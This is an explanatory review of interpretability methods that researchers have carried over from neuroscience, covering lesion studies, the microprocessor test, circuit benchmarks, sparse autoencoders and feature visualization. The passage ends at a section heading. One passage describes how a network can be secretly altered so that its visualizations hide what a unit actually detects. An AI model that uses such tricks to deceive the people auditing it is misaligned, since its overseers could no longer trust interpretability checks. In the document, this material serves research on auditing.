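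Lillicrap and Kording argue that understanding requires a compact description. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet three rules are enough never to lose. Nobody has found a short list of rules for playing Go well, and any short list leaves out many that matter. Object recognition is also hard to describe compactly, because most of the information it requires comes from a complicated world. For example, people know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, but nobody could derive these facts from a general principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress ImageNet networks below about 100,000 parameters, and that the compressed versions were no easier to read.

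They think researchers can hope to understand the architecture, objective and learning rule, because these remain compact. They expect the same of brains, and recommend that neuroscientists ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. But they allow that someone may eventually find a compact description of a trained network.

The argument is strong against summarising a whole network in a page but weaker against explaining particular behaviours. Zhou and colleagues showed that one unit in AlexNet matters for recognising bedrooms, and they didn't need to compress the network to do so. Someone who knew only the training code could not have predicted which unit it was.

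Learning can also be hard to understand even when the training code is short. Ranadive and colleagues knew the learning rule exactly, but the rise and fall of selectivity still surprised them, and they could not say how early selectivity helps later training. The history of the selective units did, however, explain something that had been puzzling in the finished network. Such explanations might also carry over well between architectures, because transformers, convolutional networks and Mamba all learn by gradient descent, though their training can proceed differently.

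### Levels of analysis

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds numbers. At the algorithmic level, it might represent them in decimal and carry digits from right to left. At the implementation level, it uses gears or silicon. The paper argues that interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the computational level. For instance, researchers look for the circuits responsible for deception, but they would first need to define what counts as lying for a language model and when they would expect it to lie.

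The levels are useful for portability because a finding can hold at one level and fail at another. For example, two cash registers can use the same algorithm but have different parts. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) applies this distinction to networks that learn modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Earlier analyses had disagreed about whether different networks solve the task in the same way. The paper finds that the networks' circuits differ but carry out the same abstract algorithm, and it attributes much of the disagreement to comparisons that mixed up the levels. The result also shows that a trained network can have a compact description, although modular addition is the sort of simple task for which Lillicrap and Kording would expect one.

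One criticism of Marr's scheme is that neural networks do not clearly separate algorithm from implementation, since the weights hold both (*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, 2025).

Hu and colleagues focus on the steps from an observation to a claim about mechanism. They ask researchers to show that a network uses the information it represents, then to establish what a component does, and then to work out how the components depend on one another. Their example for the last step is an experiment on mice that were planning a movement. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced it in both, the activity did not recover in time. Together, the results showed that each hemisphere can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which neither result could have shown alone.

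### Tuning and lesion studies of language models

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, checked several reported parallels between brains and language models in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion weights. One parallel concerns neurons tuned to numbers, which in animals often have bell-shaped response curves that peak at a preferred number. When they ranked a model's neurons by linear correlation with the number in the prompt, they found only neurons whose activation steadily rises or falls as the number increases. But a neuron that peaks at 20 on a scale from 1 to 40 has a linear correlation near zero, so this ranking could not select it. Using a criterion that allowed for other shapes, they found neurons with bell-shaped curves in every model.

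Their lesion results also depended on the method. They ablated the neurons most important for Chinese or for English and measured the damage to each language. The full double dissociation appeared in only 5 of the 17 models, because removing "English" neurons often did not hurt English significantly more than Chinese. In nine models they also ranked neurons by the strength of their firing for each language, and with this ranking the English effect became significant in seven of them. The only parallel that held in every model was that a linear readout could recover the latitude and longitude of cities, which shows that the information is present but not that the models use it.

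Roll and colleagues compared damaged language models with people who have aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. They zeroed parts of the attention and MLP weights in five models of about a billion weights each and scored 112,426 outputs for clinical symptoms. MLP damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage led to relatively more problems with fluency and word form. This difference was small but consistent across three model families. The overall mix of symptoms differed greatly from that of human patients.

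*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports a closer resemblance, but its procedure was designed to produce one. The procedure removes attention heads until a classifier trained on patients' speech labels the model's retelling of Cinderella, or its instructions for making a sandwich, as the target type of aphasia. This succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts across 11 models. Four of the models were Qwen3.5 models with linear attention, a recurrent alternative to standard attention, so the procedure isn't limited to ordinary transformers.

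The interpretation had less support. On new prompts, the lesions still damaged the models' language, but they produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers. If the removed heads corresponded to a brain area whose loss causes Broca's aphasia, the same symptoms should have appeared whatever the prompt.

Choosing a replacement value for lesioned units is another difficulty. Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to zero did less damage to convolutional networks than setting them to their average. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) warns that zeroing units in language models can push activations far outside their normal range. It argues that the "language network" other researchers had located in this way might just be a set of neurons with unusually large activations. Roll and colleagues got similar results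 with zeros and averages, but this comparison needs to be repeated on each new architecture.

Mamba has been studied less in this way. In one small hobby project, a heavily simplified Mamba learned to tell whether the sum of two numbers is divisible by a certain prime. The model's gates, which control how much of the old state it keeps, were recorded throughout training. The recordings were then analyzed with tensor decomposition, a technique used in computational neuroscience, which split them into a few components, each with its own profile over training time, tokens and gates. Some components tracked the progress of learning, and the results differed between odd and even sums. The technique needed no attention heads and ran without difficulty. But the project didn't test the effect of altering the gates, so it's unclear whether the model uses the difference between odd and even sums.

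## The microprocessor test and other systems that are not neural networks

Nobody knows exactly how a brain or a large trained network works, so it is hard to tell whether a method has explained one correctly. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by testing neuroscience methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers such as the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that shows the state of every transistor and wire at any moment.

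The idea came from a 2002 essay by Yuri Lazebnik, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Lazebnik imagined biologists collecting many identical radios, shooting them with metal particles and recording which damaged parts went with which faults. They would show that they understood the radio by fixing a broken one. Jonas and Kording wanted a system more complex than a radio but just as well understood.

A processor repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out. An instruction might be to add the contents of two registers, which each store one byte. The decoder then switches on the arithmetic unit, which contains adders made of logic gates, each built from a few transistors. Jonas and Kording judged each method by how close it brought them to this description, which electrical engineering students learn.

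"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" used three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". The simulator was too slow for anyone to play them, so each simulation covered ten seconds of the game starting up.

### The "Donkey Kong transistor"

To lesion a transistor, Jonas and Kording forced it permanently on. They counted the lesion as harmful if the game never drew its first frame. By this test, 1,565 transistors made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, 200 stopped two and 186 stopped only one. (The figures add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

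Each transistor in the last group helps with some simple function, such as adding two bits. None is specific to Donkey Kong, which is a program in memory outside the processor. Suppose that Donkey Kong's start-up code uses an instruction that the other two games don't use in their first ten seconds. Breaking a transistor needed only for that instruction would stop only Donkey Kong. But any other game that used the instruction would also fail, and a version of Donkey Kong written without it would run on the damaged chip, so the lesion result is correct for these three games but misleading about what the transistor does.

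### What the other methods found

Connectomics, the mapping of neural wiring, was useful for the simulator, which depends on the wiring diagram, but less useful for finding out what the parts do. In *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*, Jonas and Kording had run a clustering algorithm on the region of the chip that holds three of its registers, sorting the transistors into types by their connections. One type stores a state between clock ticks, two mostly invert signals, and another controls how the registers exchange data with a shared line. These groups are real, although the chip has only one physical kind of transistor. But the algorithm supplied only the groups, and working out what each one was for required prior knowledge of the chip.

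To plot tuning curves, Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a spike and compared every transistor's spike rate with the brightness of the latest pixel. A few transistors showed strong tuning. None of the five they present has a direct role in setting brightness, and they suspect that the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, if the title screen is bright and runs its own code, any transistor that switches on often during that code will look tuned to brightness.

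The remaining methods analyse groups of transistors. Local field potentials are averages of activity over a region. Granger causality tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's activity better than that other region's own past does alone. Dimensionality reduction summarises the activity of all the transistors with a few patterns.

| Method | What it appeared to show | What the chip really does |
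| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlations among 64 transistors | Pairs are almost independent, but the group has coordinated patterns, as in real neurons | The transistors interact in very simple ways |
| Local field potentials | Each region has its own rhythms, with a frequency spectrum like a brain's | The rhythms are by-products of the computation and carry no messages between regions |
| Granger causality | The decoder affects the status bits, and the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results. In Pitfall the accumulator doesn't affect the registers. In Donkey Kong the two parts of the decoder communicate | The first two claims are true. The accumulator does affect the registers, and the parts of the decoder work independently |
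| Dimensionality reduction | Some patterns follow the clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory | Both signals exist, but they explain little about how the chip processes information |

Dimensionality reduction came closest to succeeding. Jonas and Kording used non-negative matrix factorisation, which, like sparse coding, represents activity as a sum of learned patterns. They chose six patterns because that number gave the most readable results, then compared each pattern with 25 known signals inside the chip. They could not have checked which patterns were meaningful without already knowing those signals.

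### Is the chip a fair comparison?

To get from the chip to doubts about interpretability, one needs four premises:

1. On the chip, these methods give orderly results that resemble results from brains.
2. Those results don't explain how the chip works.
3. Neural networks are no easier for these methods than the chip is.
4. Interpretability relies on the same methods.

If all four hold, orderly results from a neural network are not evidence that anyone has explained it.

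The experiments support the first two premises well. Jonas and Kording defend the third by comparing the chip with brains, noting that the chip has only one kind of transistor, behaves deterministically and allows any manipulation. An artificial network shares the last two advantages, so these reasons apply less to it. The fourth premise is only partly true. Interpretability researchers study tuning and remove single units, but they also use activation patching, which Jonas and Kording didn't try. Neuroscientists disagreed about the comparison from the start. In the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Anthony Zador said he didn't necessarily disagree with the paper's doubts, while Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading".

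One reply is that starting a video game involves many computations at once. Jonas and Kording accept this, and say that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had performed the same arithmetic operation at every step. Interpretability researchers often isolate a behaviour by comparing prompts that differ in one respect, such as the name of a landmark. But to isolate addition in the chip, a researcher must first suspect that the chip adds. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026), a speculative paper, concludes that the chip study lacked a theory of which structures do which jobs, and that more data would not have helped. Researchers can often guess a language model's task from its output, but the intermediate steps are harder to guess.

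Another reply is that damaging one component at a time is too crude. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) tested this on a small network evolved to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, compared with 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections had little effect, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. Without that connection, the neuron presumably kept sending signals, but the wrong ones.

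They then lesioned many combinations of neurons and computed each neuron's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average amount the score rises when that neuron is added, taken over many random orders of adding the neurons. Suppose a network scores 100 with either A or B present and 0 with neither. Removing just one of them changes nothing, so both look unimportant when lesioned singly. When neurons are added in random order, whichever of the two comes first adds 100 and the other adds 0, so each averages 50. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network.

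Shapley values would help less on the chip. If removing either of two transistors stops a game from starting, the calculation treats them as interchangeable and gives them equal values. The 1,560 transistors that every game needs would all tie, whether they belong to an adder or to the decoder, unless a second lesion sometimes repaired the damage from the first. Better lesions can correct a ranking of components, but the ranking doesn't show what any of them computes.

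The third reply, and the most interesting for neural networks, comes from *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist. It points out that engineers design computers in isolated layers, so people who design transistors and people who program games hardly think about each other's work. Training, by contrast, adjusts a network's weights according to their effect on its output, which makes individual units more likely to track things in the outside world. The essay offers this explanation as a guess, but it cites the many interpretable units that researchers have found and used to steer networks.

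Some evidence supports this. The bed-detecting unit in AlexNet mattered most for classifying youth hostels and bedrooms, whereas the chip's "brightness" transistors had no direct connection with brightness. But training doesn't make activity a reliable guide to function. *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* examined a network trained to predict a chaotic time series. The activity of the unit with the largest output weight varied little, but its contribution to the output varied a good deal. The opposite was true of the unit with the smallest weight.

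Researchers who study language models can also make mistakes like concluding that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. In Venkatesh's work, a first-layer head in Qwen ranked highest for two tasks, and anyone who had tested only one of them could have concluded that the head was specific to that task.

### Transformers with known circuits

Jonas's *The Neurophysiology of Classical Computation* describes a circular problem in which scientists need suitable data to test their analysis methods, but need tested methods to tell which data are suitable. Jonas and Kording therefore proposed checking methods on systems whose workings are already known. Interpretability researchers have since built transformers for this purpose.

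*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights without training. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond roughly to attention and MLP layers. One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x, a, c, x, it outputs 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled model, an MLP marks each position with 1 if its token is "x" and 0 otherwise, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so a researcher can check an explanation of the model directly against the program.

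Methods do well on such tidy models. ACDC, the algorithm introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), tests connections by patching and discards those with little effect. When it patched with zeros, it recovered the circuits of toy models completely. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a network to translate Tracr weights back into RASP. The network reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of the programs it produced were functionally equivalent to the originals.

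Trained transformers are much messier than Tracr models, which have no superposition and whose weights and activations are mostly zero. Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the original's, where 1 would mean the same direction. The compressed model stored each token's target position as a single number instead of giving every position its own dimension, so the program was no longer an exact description of the model.

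In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead planted circuits by training. They ran a Tracr model and a new transformer side by side, patched corresponding activations in both, and penalised any difference between the outputs. They added a second penalty whenever swapping an activation outside the planted circuit changed the new model's output. Without it, components outside the circuit performed part of the computation. The collection has 86 models, whose weights look much more like those of ordinary trained transformers than Tracr weights do.

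In earlier tests, which relied on circuits that people had worked out by hand, ACDC did about as well as subnetwork probing, which learns by gradient descent which components to keep. On 16 InterpBench models, where the correct circuits are known, ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). It also beat edge attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, but not a refined version called EAP-ig. The comparison may be unfair to gradient-based methods, because these models have unusually small gradients, possibly because of their special training.

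Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, used sparse regression to find which earlier activations predict later ones. Their method matched the accuracy of EAP-ig on InterpBench without any interventions. This is surprising because Granger causality, which also relies on prediction, did poorly on the chip. One advantage is that information in a transformer flows from earlier layers to later ones, so the regression doesn't have to determine the direction of influence.

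After finding a circuit, researchers still need to explain what its components do. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents 84 InterpBench circuits and asked what each component does. The best agent chose the right label from five options for 79% of the components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common label. Descriptions in the agents' own words scored at most 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses but made mistakes when testing them.

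InterpBench has limits too. Each model has only one small circuit, and when Gupta and colleagues set components outside the circuit to zero, the output sometimes changed. They say this may mean that the planted circuits are not entirely the true ones, though zeroing is an unreliable test. Planting circuits is also difficult. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) started with 30 further programs and produced eight usable models, mostly because the trained transformers didn't reproduce the programs' behaviour on new inputs.

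The InterpBench models have too few features for a useful test of SAEs, so researchers generate artificial activations instead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, made each activation a combination of about 20 of them, and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and sparsity. Three types of SAE explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them in one of the two settings tested. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

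Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found the same gap between reconstruction and feature quality with more realistic artificial features. They argue that an SAE that fails on data designed to suit it is unlikely to work on a real language model. Passing is less informative than failing, and Lindner and colleagues likewise call success on compiled models a minimum requirement.

All the planted circuits described here are in transformers. An equivalent test for Mamba would need programs written in terms of state updates, because RASP moves information between positions the way attention does.

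### Tree ensembles, programs and logic circuits

According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), mechanistic interpretability assumes that a simpler algorithm can explain a network's behaviour and that a sparse part of the network implements that algorithm. Neither assumption refers to neurons. In practice, circuit discovery requires components with known connections, values that a researcher can overwrite, and a measure of the output. A sparse autoencoder requires vectors that are sparse sums of directions, and testing its features requires a way to put altered vectors back into the system.

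| Step | Tree ensemble | Symbolic program | Logic circuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrite a value with one from another input | Yes, for each tree's output | Yes, if both runs reach the same point | Yes, for each wire |
| Replace a value with its average | Yes, for each tree's output | Only for numerical variables | No, because a wire carries only 0 or 1 |
| Estimate effects with gradients | Only in the final sum | Only through differentiable operations | No |
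| Train an SAE | Yes, on a list of the leaves reached | Only after turning variables into vectors | Yes, on a list of wire values |
| Run the system on the SAE's reconstruction | Yes, through the final sum | Depends on how the variables became vectors | Only after rounding to 0 or 1 |

Nobody appears to have published tests of SAEs or circuit discovery on tree ensembles, logic circuits or microprocessors. Tracr and InterpBench are a partial substitute for such tests on symbolic programs, but they turn the program into a transformer before anyone analyses it.

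A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input and gives a prediction at the leaf it reaches. A boosted ensemble adds up the predictions of many trees. Each tree's contribution to the result is therefore exact, as in direct logit attribution, but there is no circuit of trees to discover, because no tree takes another's output as input. An SAE could at best find groups of leaves that tend to occur together, because its input would already be sparse and each entry would already have a precise meaning. With 500 trees of up to 64 leaves each, that input could have 32,000 entries, one per leaf, of which exactly 500 are 1.

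Researchers usually explain tree ensembles by extracting rules, each listing the conditions on the path to a leaf. In an example from *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025), a single tree accounts for 28% of the variance in household income and an ensemble of 500 trees accounts for 55%. Each of the ensemble's rules can be read, but there are too many of them, and some are too complex for a person to follow. The difficulty is compressing the rules without losing the extra accuracy. This is closer to Lillicrap and Kording's worry about compact descriptions than to the problem of polysemantic neurons.

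In an ordinary program, patching means saving a variable's value from one run and inserting it into another. This works as long as the two runs follow the same steps. If the program runs a loop three times on one input and five times on another, the researcher has to decide which iterations correspond, much as they have to match token positions when patching between prompts of different lengths in a language model.

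Patching is the method best suited to logic circuits. A one-bit adder that receives 1 and 1 outputs a sum bit of 0 and a carry bit of 1. If a researcher overwrites the first input with a 0 from another run, the sum bit becomes 1 and the carry bit becomes 0. Repeating this for all four combinations of inputs gives the adder's complete truth table. An SAE is less suitable because, when a number takes all values equally often, each of its bits is 0 as often as 1, so the bits aren't sparse.

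A whole processor is harder to analyze than an adder because its outputs feed back into its registers. One could treat each clock tick as a separate copy of the circuit, but the graph would then grow with every tick. It is more practical to control exactly what code the chip runs while testing its parts, as Jonas and Kording suggest.

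## Feature visualization from image models to language models

A researcher plotting a tuning curve has to choose the stimuli in advance and may leave out the one that activates the unit most strongly. Feature visualization instead constructs a stimulus by searching for the input that activates the unit as strongly as possible, and the researcher then examines the result. The method comes from work on image networks, where it helped researchers identify units such as InceptionV1's curve detectors.

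### Changing the input instead of the weights

The aim is to find the input

x* = argmax_x [a(x) − λR(x)]

where a(x) is the unit's activation for input x, R(x) is a regulariser that penalises unnatural inputs, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. The usual way to search is gradient ascent, which keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the pixels. The researcher starts from random noise, computes how a slight change in each pixel would affect the objective, moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises it, and repeats. As *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, this is possible for any network in which one can compute these gradients.

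Suppose an image has two pixels and a unit computes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). At (0.1, 0.1) the activation is 0.1. The gradient is (2, −1), so a step of size 0.1 leads to (0.3, 0) and raises the activation to 0.6. Without a regulariser, further steps would raise the activation without limit. If we subtract a penalty λR(x), with R(x) = x₁² + x₂² and λ = 1, the search converges to (1, −0.5), where the activation is 2.5. *SALVE* (2025) combines this penalty on large pixel values with one on differences between neighbouring pixels.

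Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, applied the method to InceptionV1, usually maximising a whole channel, the map of where one pattern occurs. Without a regulariser, they got images full of fine, noise-like patterns that activate the unit strongly but don't occur in photographs. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels suppresses this noise, but also real edges. Shifting, rotating and scaling the image slightly at random before each step favours patterns that still activate the unit after such changes. A generative model trained on photographs gives the most realistic results, but makes it hard to tell what came from the network under study and what came from the generative model.

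For most of their own images, they used random transformations and adjusted the waves that add up to the image (its Fourier components) instead of adjusting pixels directly. They did this over 2,560 steps.

A single image can still mislead about what a neuron detects. One neuron's visualization showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that it detected the tops of dogs' heads. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert then generated several images at once, rewarding differences between them. Some had no eyes, which suggested that the neuron responds mostly to fur texture. Photographs that activated the neuron broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

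### Doubts about the method on image networks

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a unit responds to. Participants saw reference images that activate an InceptionV1 channel very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference images and 92% with photographs, compared with 50% for guessing, and experts did no better than lay people. Correct answers also came almost four seconds sooner on average when the reference images were photographs.

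The task may favour photographs because participants had to make predictions about other photographs, though that is what people usually want an explanation for. The new photographs came from the extremes of each channel's range, so both scores are probably higher than they would be for typical images.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that someone with access to a network can make its visualizations show anything. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1, with a classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during gradient ascent. The circuit passes on the signal of a feather-detecting unit when the input is a photograph and that of a doughnut-detecting unit when it is synthetic, so its output responds to feathers in normal use but its visualization shows a doughnut. Manipulating the whole last layer this way lowered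 the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This is a problem for an auditor who doesn't trust the developer, but few networks contain such a trap. Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unmodified InceptionV1. They visualized its output classes and compared the activations from these images with those from photographs, layer by layer. In about the first two thirds of the layers, the activations from a visualization of a class were no more similar to those from photographs of that class than the activations from photographs of unrelated classes were. The similarity rose only in the last third. So even when a visualization activates the right output unit, it can do so through different intermediate activations than a photograph does.

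Geirhos and colleagues also proved that knowing a function's highest and lowest values and where they occur doesn't guarantee a better prediction elsewhere than guessing the midpoint. This holds even if the function is known to be a neural network. But the theorem covers the worst case. Borowski's participants had much the same information and did far better than chance, so the units of real networks must be more regular than the theorem assumes. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

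### Vision transformers and CLIP

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. Its input still consists of pixels, so gradient ascent runs on it without modification. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) compared several methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers by generating images for ImageNet classes and measuring how often the network used to generate each image assigned it to the intended class. MACO, one of the older methods, fixes the strength of each Fourier component at a value typical of real images and adjusts only its phase.

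| Network | Type | 2017 method | MACO | VITAL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet50 | Convolutional | 21% | 29% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | Convolutional | 16% | 9% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | Convolutional | 60% | 66% | 99.97% |
| ViT-L-16 | Transformer | 25% | 44% | 99.8% |
| ViT-L-32 | Transformer | 17% | 25% | 89.6% |

The older methods often produced repetitive, unrecognisable images for the transformers, but they did about as badly on two of the three convolutional networks. The change of architecture therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the poor images.

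VITAL does better by adjusting the image until activations in earlier layers have a similar distribution to those produced by real reference images, instead of purely maximising activation. In a study, 58 participants also rated its images of inner neurons well above MACO's. But for an output class, the reference images are photographs of that class, so some of the improvement may come from the photographs and not from what the unit detects.

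Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, criticise both gradient ascent and collecting photographs above an activation threshold. Many of the collected photographs lie only just above the threshold, so moving it slightly can change what the unit appears to represent. They propose drawing images with probability proportional to p(x)·exp(βs(x)), where p(x) is how likely the image is among natural images and s(x) is the unit's activation. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary images, and a larger β favours images that activate the unit more. They sample with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and apply the method to features of DINOv3, a recent vision model. This again makes it difficult to separate the network's contribution from the generator's.

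Feature visualization also contributed to a well-known finding about CLIP, a model OpenAI trained to match images with captions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) reports that some of CLIP's neurons respond to one concept in several forms. For example, a "Spider-Man" neuron responds to pictures of the character and to the written word "spider". The Bau Lab's course page *Neuron Interpretation* compares it to a neuron in the human hippocampus that responded to photographs of Halle Berry as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to her written name.

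The CLIP model that Goh and colleagues mainly studied has a convolutional image network, so this success shows that the method works with a new kind of training, but doesn't show that it works on a new architecture. They also struggled to make feature visualization work on the largest CLIP models and could not identify why.

### Why text breaks gradient ascent

*What does BERT dream of?* (Bäuerle and Wexler, 2020) points out that a pixel can change gradually from green to red, but the word "green" can't change gradually into the word "red". A language model converts each token into a vector of continuous numbers, called an embedding, and gradient ascent can adjust these vectors to produce a high activation. But the resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any token, and replacing each one with the nearest real token can lose the high activation.

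The regularisers used for image models don't help with language models. They rely on the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours and that a dog is still recognisable when the picture shifts or rotates a little. In text, adjacent words need not be similar, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

Bäuerle and Wexler tried to get around this by feeding BERT weighted mixtures of tokens and gradually forcing each mixture towards a single token. They started from sentences that already activated the chosen neuron strongly. Even a successful run turned the sentence into gibberish, and runs often ended with a lower activation. In one case, "hands" would have activated the neuron most, but the search ruled it out early and ended with three fragments of words that barely activated the neuron. In another, the neuron responded to "for" but hardly at all to the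 tokens with the most similar embeddings, so the search had no gradient to follow.

### Optimising prompts for neurons and features

Later methods searched over actual tokens rather than the continuous space between them. In *Fluent dreaming for language models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) adapted a technique for finding prompts that make a model misbehave. They used the gradient to shortlist replacements for each token, tried some of them, and kept the best prompts. Their objective has the same form as the image objective, but R(x) measures how improbable the text is under a language model. They ran the search with eight values of λ at once to get prompts ranging from fluent to strongly activating.

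On the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, this worked well for a neuron that responds to phrases like "for example". The search found misspellings such as "exmaple" and odd combinations such as "ie example, if" that a dataset would be unlikely to contain. The prompts for other neurons are much harder to interpret. One of the more fluent ones, "HELSTON but has not escaped entirely un", gives little idea of what the neuron does. The results also depended on luck, since the highest activation for the "example" neuron ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 over 60 runs. Baeumel and colleagues concluded in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) that single neurons in BERT don't represent clear-cut units such as words, which may be part of the problem.

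More recent work therefore optimises prompts for SAE features. *ContextBench* (Graham et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark for this task and improved fluency by having other language models rewrite parts of the prompt. *ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) started from text to which the model assigns high probability, and kept several groups of prompts apart so that the search would not converge too early. It reached a higher activation than the older gradient-based search on 70% of the 486 Gemma 2 2B features tested.

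Three raters also found ADAPT's prompts significantly easier to interpret. But the raters had already seen dataset examples and an explanation of each feature, so they were judging whether a prompt fitted a known pattern. The study doesn't show that anyone could have discovered the pattern from the prompt alone.

Cardoso and colleagues also tested two assumptions behind the earlier work. A fluency penalty made the older search less effective and its prompts no easier to interpret. The gradient was also a poor guide to which token to try. Its highest-ranked tokens gave some of the largest improvements, but tokens low on the shortlist were almost as likely to bring some improvement.

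### Reading dataset examples instead

Most researchers who study language models run the model on a large body of text, record each unit's activations and read the passages that activate it most, rather than optimising prompts. These passages are real text, so they need no regulariser.

Dataset search also takes less compute when there are many units to study. One ADAPT run takes about 80 seconds, so covering the roughly 16,000 features in one of the dictionaries that Cardoso and colleagues used would take about 15 days on a single GPU. A single pass through the text gives examples for all of them. Optimisation reaches higher activations, but not necessarily with readable text. Thompson and colleagues compared the two approaches on random directions in Pythia's residual stream and found that a search through 100 million tokens of text did slightly better than optimisation when they counted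 only reasonably fluent prompts.

The examples that most activate a unit can reflect the dataset as much as the unit. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked up the top sentences for neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Those from a set of Quora questions were about the meanings of songs. Those from Wikipedia described historical events and began with dates, and those from novels showed people taking objects out of pockets and bags. Each dataset alone suggested a clear but different interpretation of the neuron.

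The same thing happened with other neurons. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14% of random sets. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and nearby sentences tend to be similar. The sentences furthest in any direction within one dataset are therefore likely to share a topic, whether or not the direction means anything in general.

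In Bolukbasi et al.'s study of BERT, random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did (82%). But in InceptionV1, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert found that random directions were interpretable less often than neurons. The results may differ because Bolukbasi et al.'s "neurons" are coordinates of the output vector of BERT's last layer, not neurons inside an MLP, and that vector space may have no privileged basis. MLP neurons and SAE features might be more consistent across datasets, but confirming this requires testing them on several.

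### Which steps carried over

| Step | Image networks | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choose a target | Neuron, channel or class | Neuron, SAE feature or output token |
| Choose a starting point | Random noise | Random tokens, or text that the model finds likely |
| Change the input | Small steps along the gradient | Swaps of whole tokens, with the gradient used to shortlist candidates |
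| Keep the input natural | Smoothness penalties, random transformations, Fourier components | A fluency penalty, which may not help |

Researchers still ask which inputs activate each unit most, but they had to replace most of the procedure for answering that question. Adapting the method from convolutional networks to vision transformers took much less rebuilding than adapting it from pixels to text, so the type of input matters more here than the architecture. Dataset search needs only recordable activations, not gradients or continuous inputs, so it should run on Mamba or a mixture-of-experts model without modification. Nothing in Bolukbasi and colleagues' explanation of the interpretability illusion is specific to transformers, so researchers would need to compare several datasets on those models too.

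## Circuit analysis from image models to transformers

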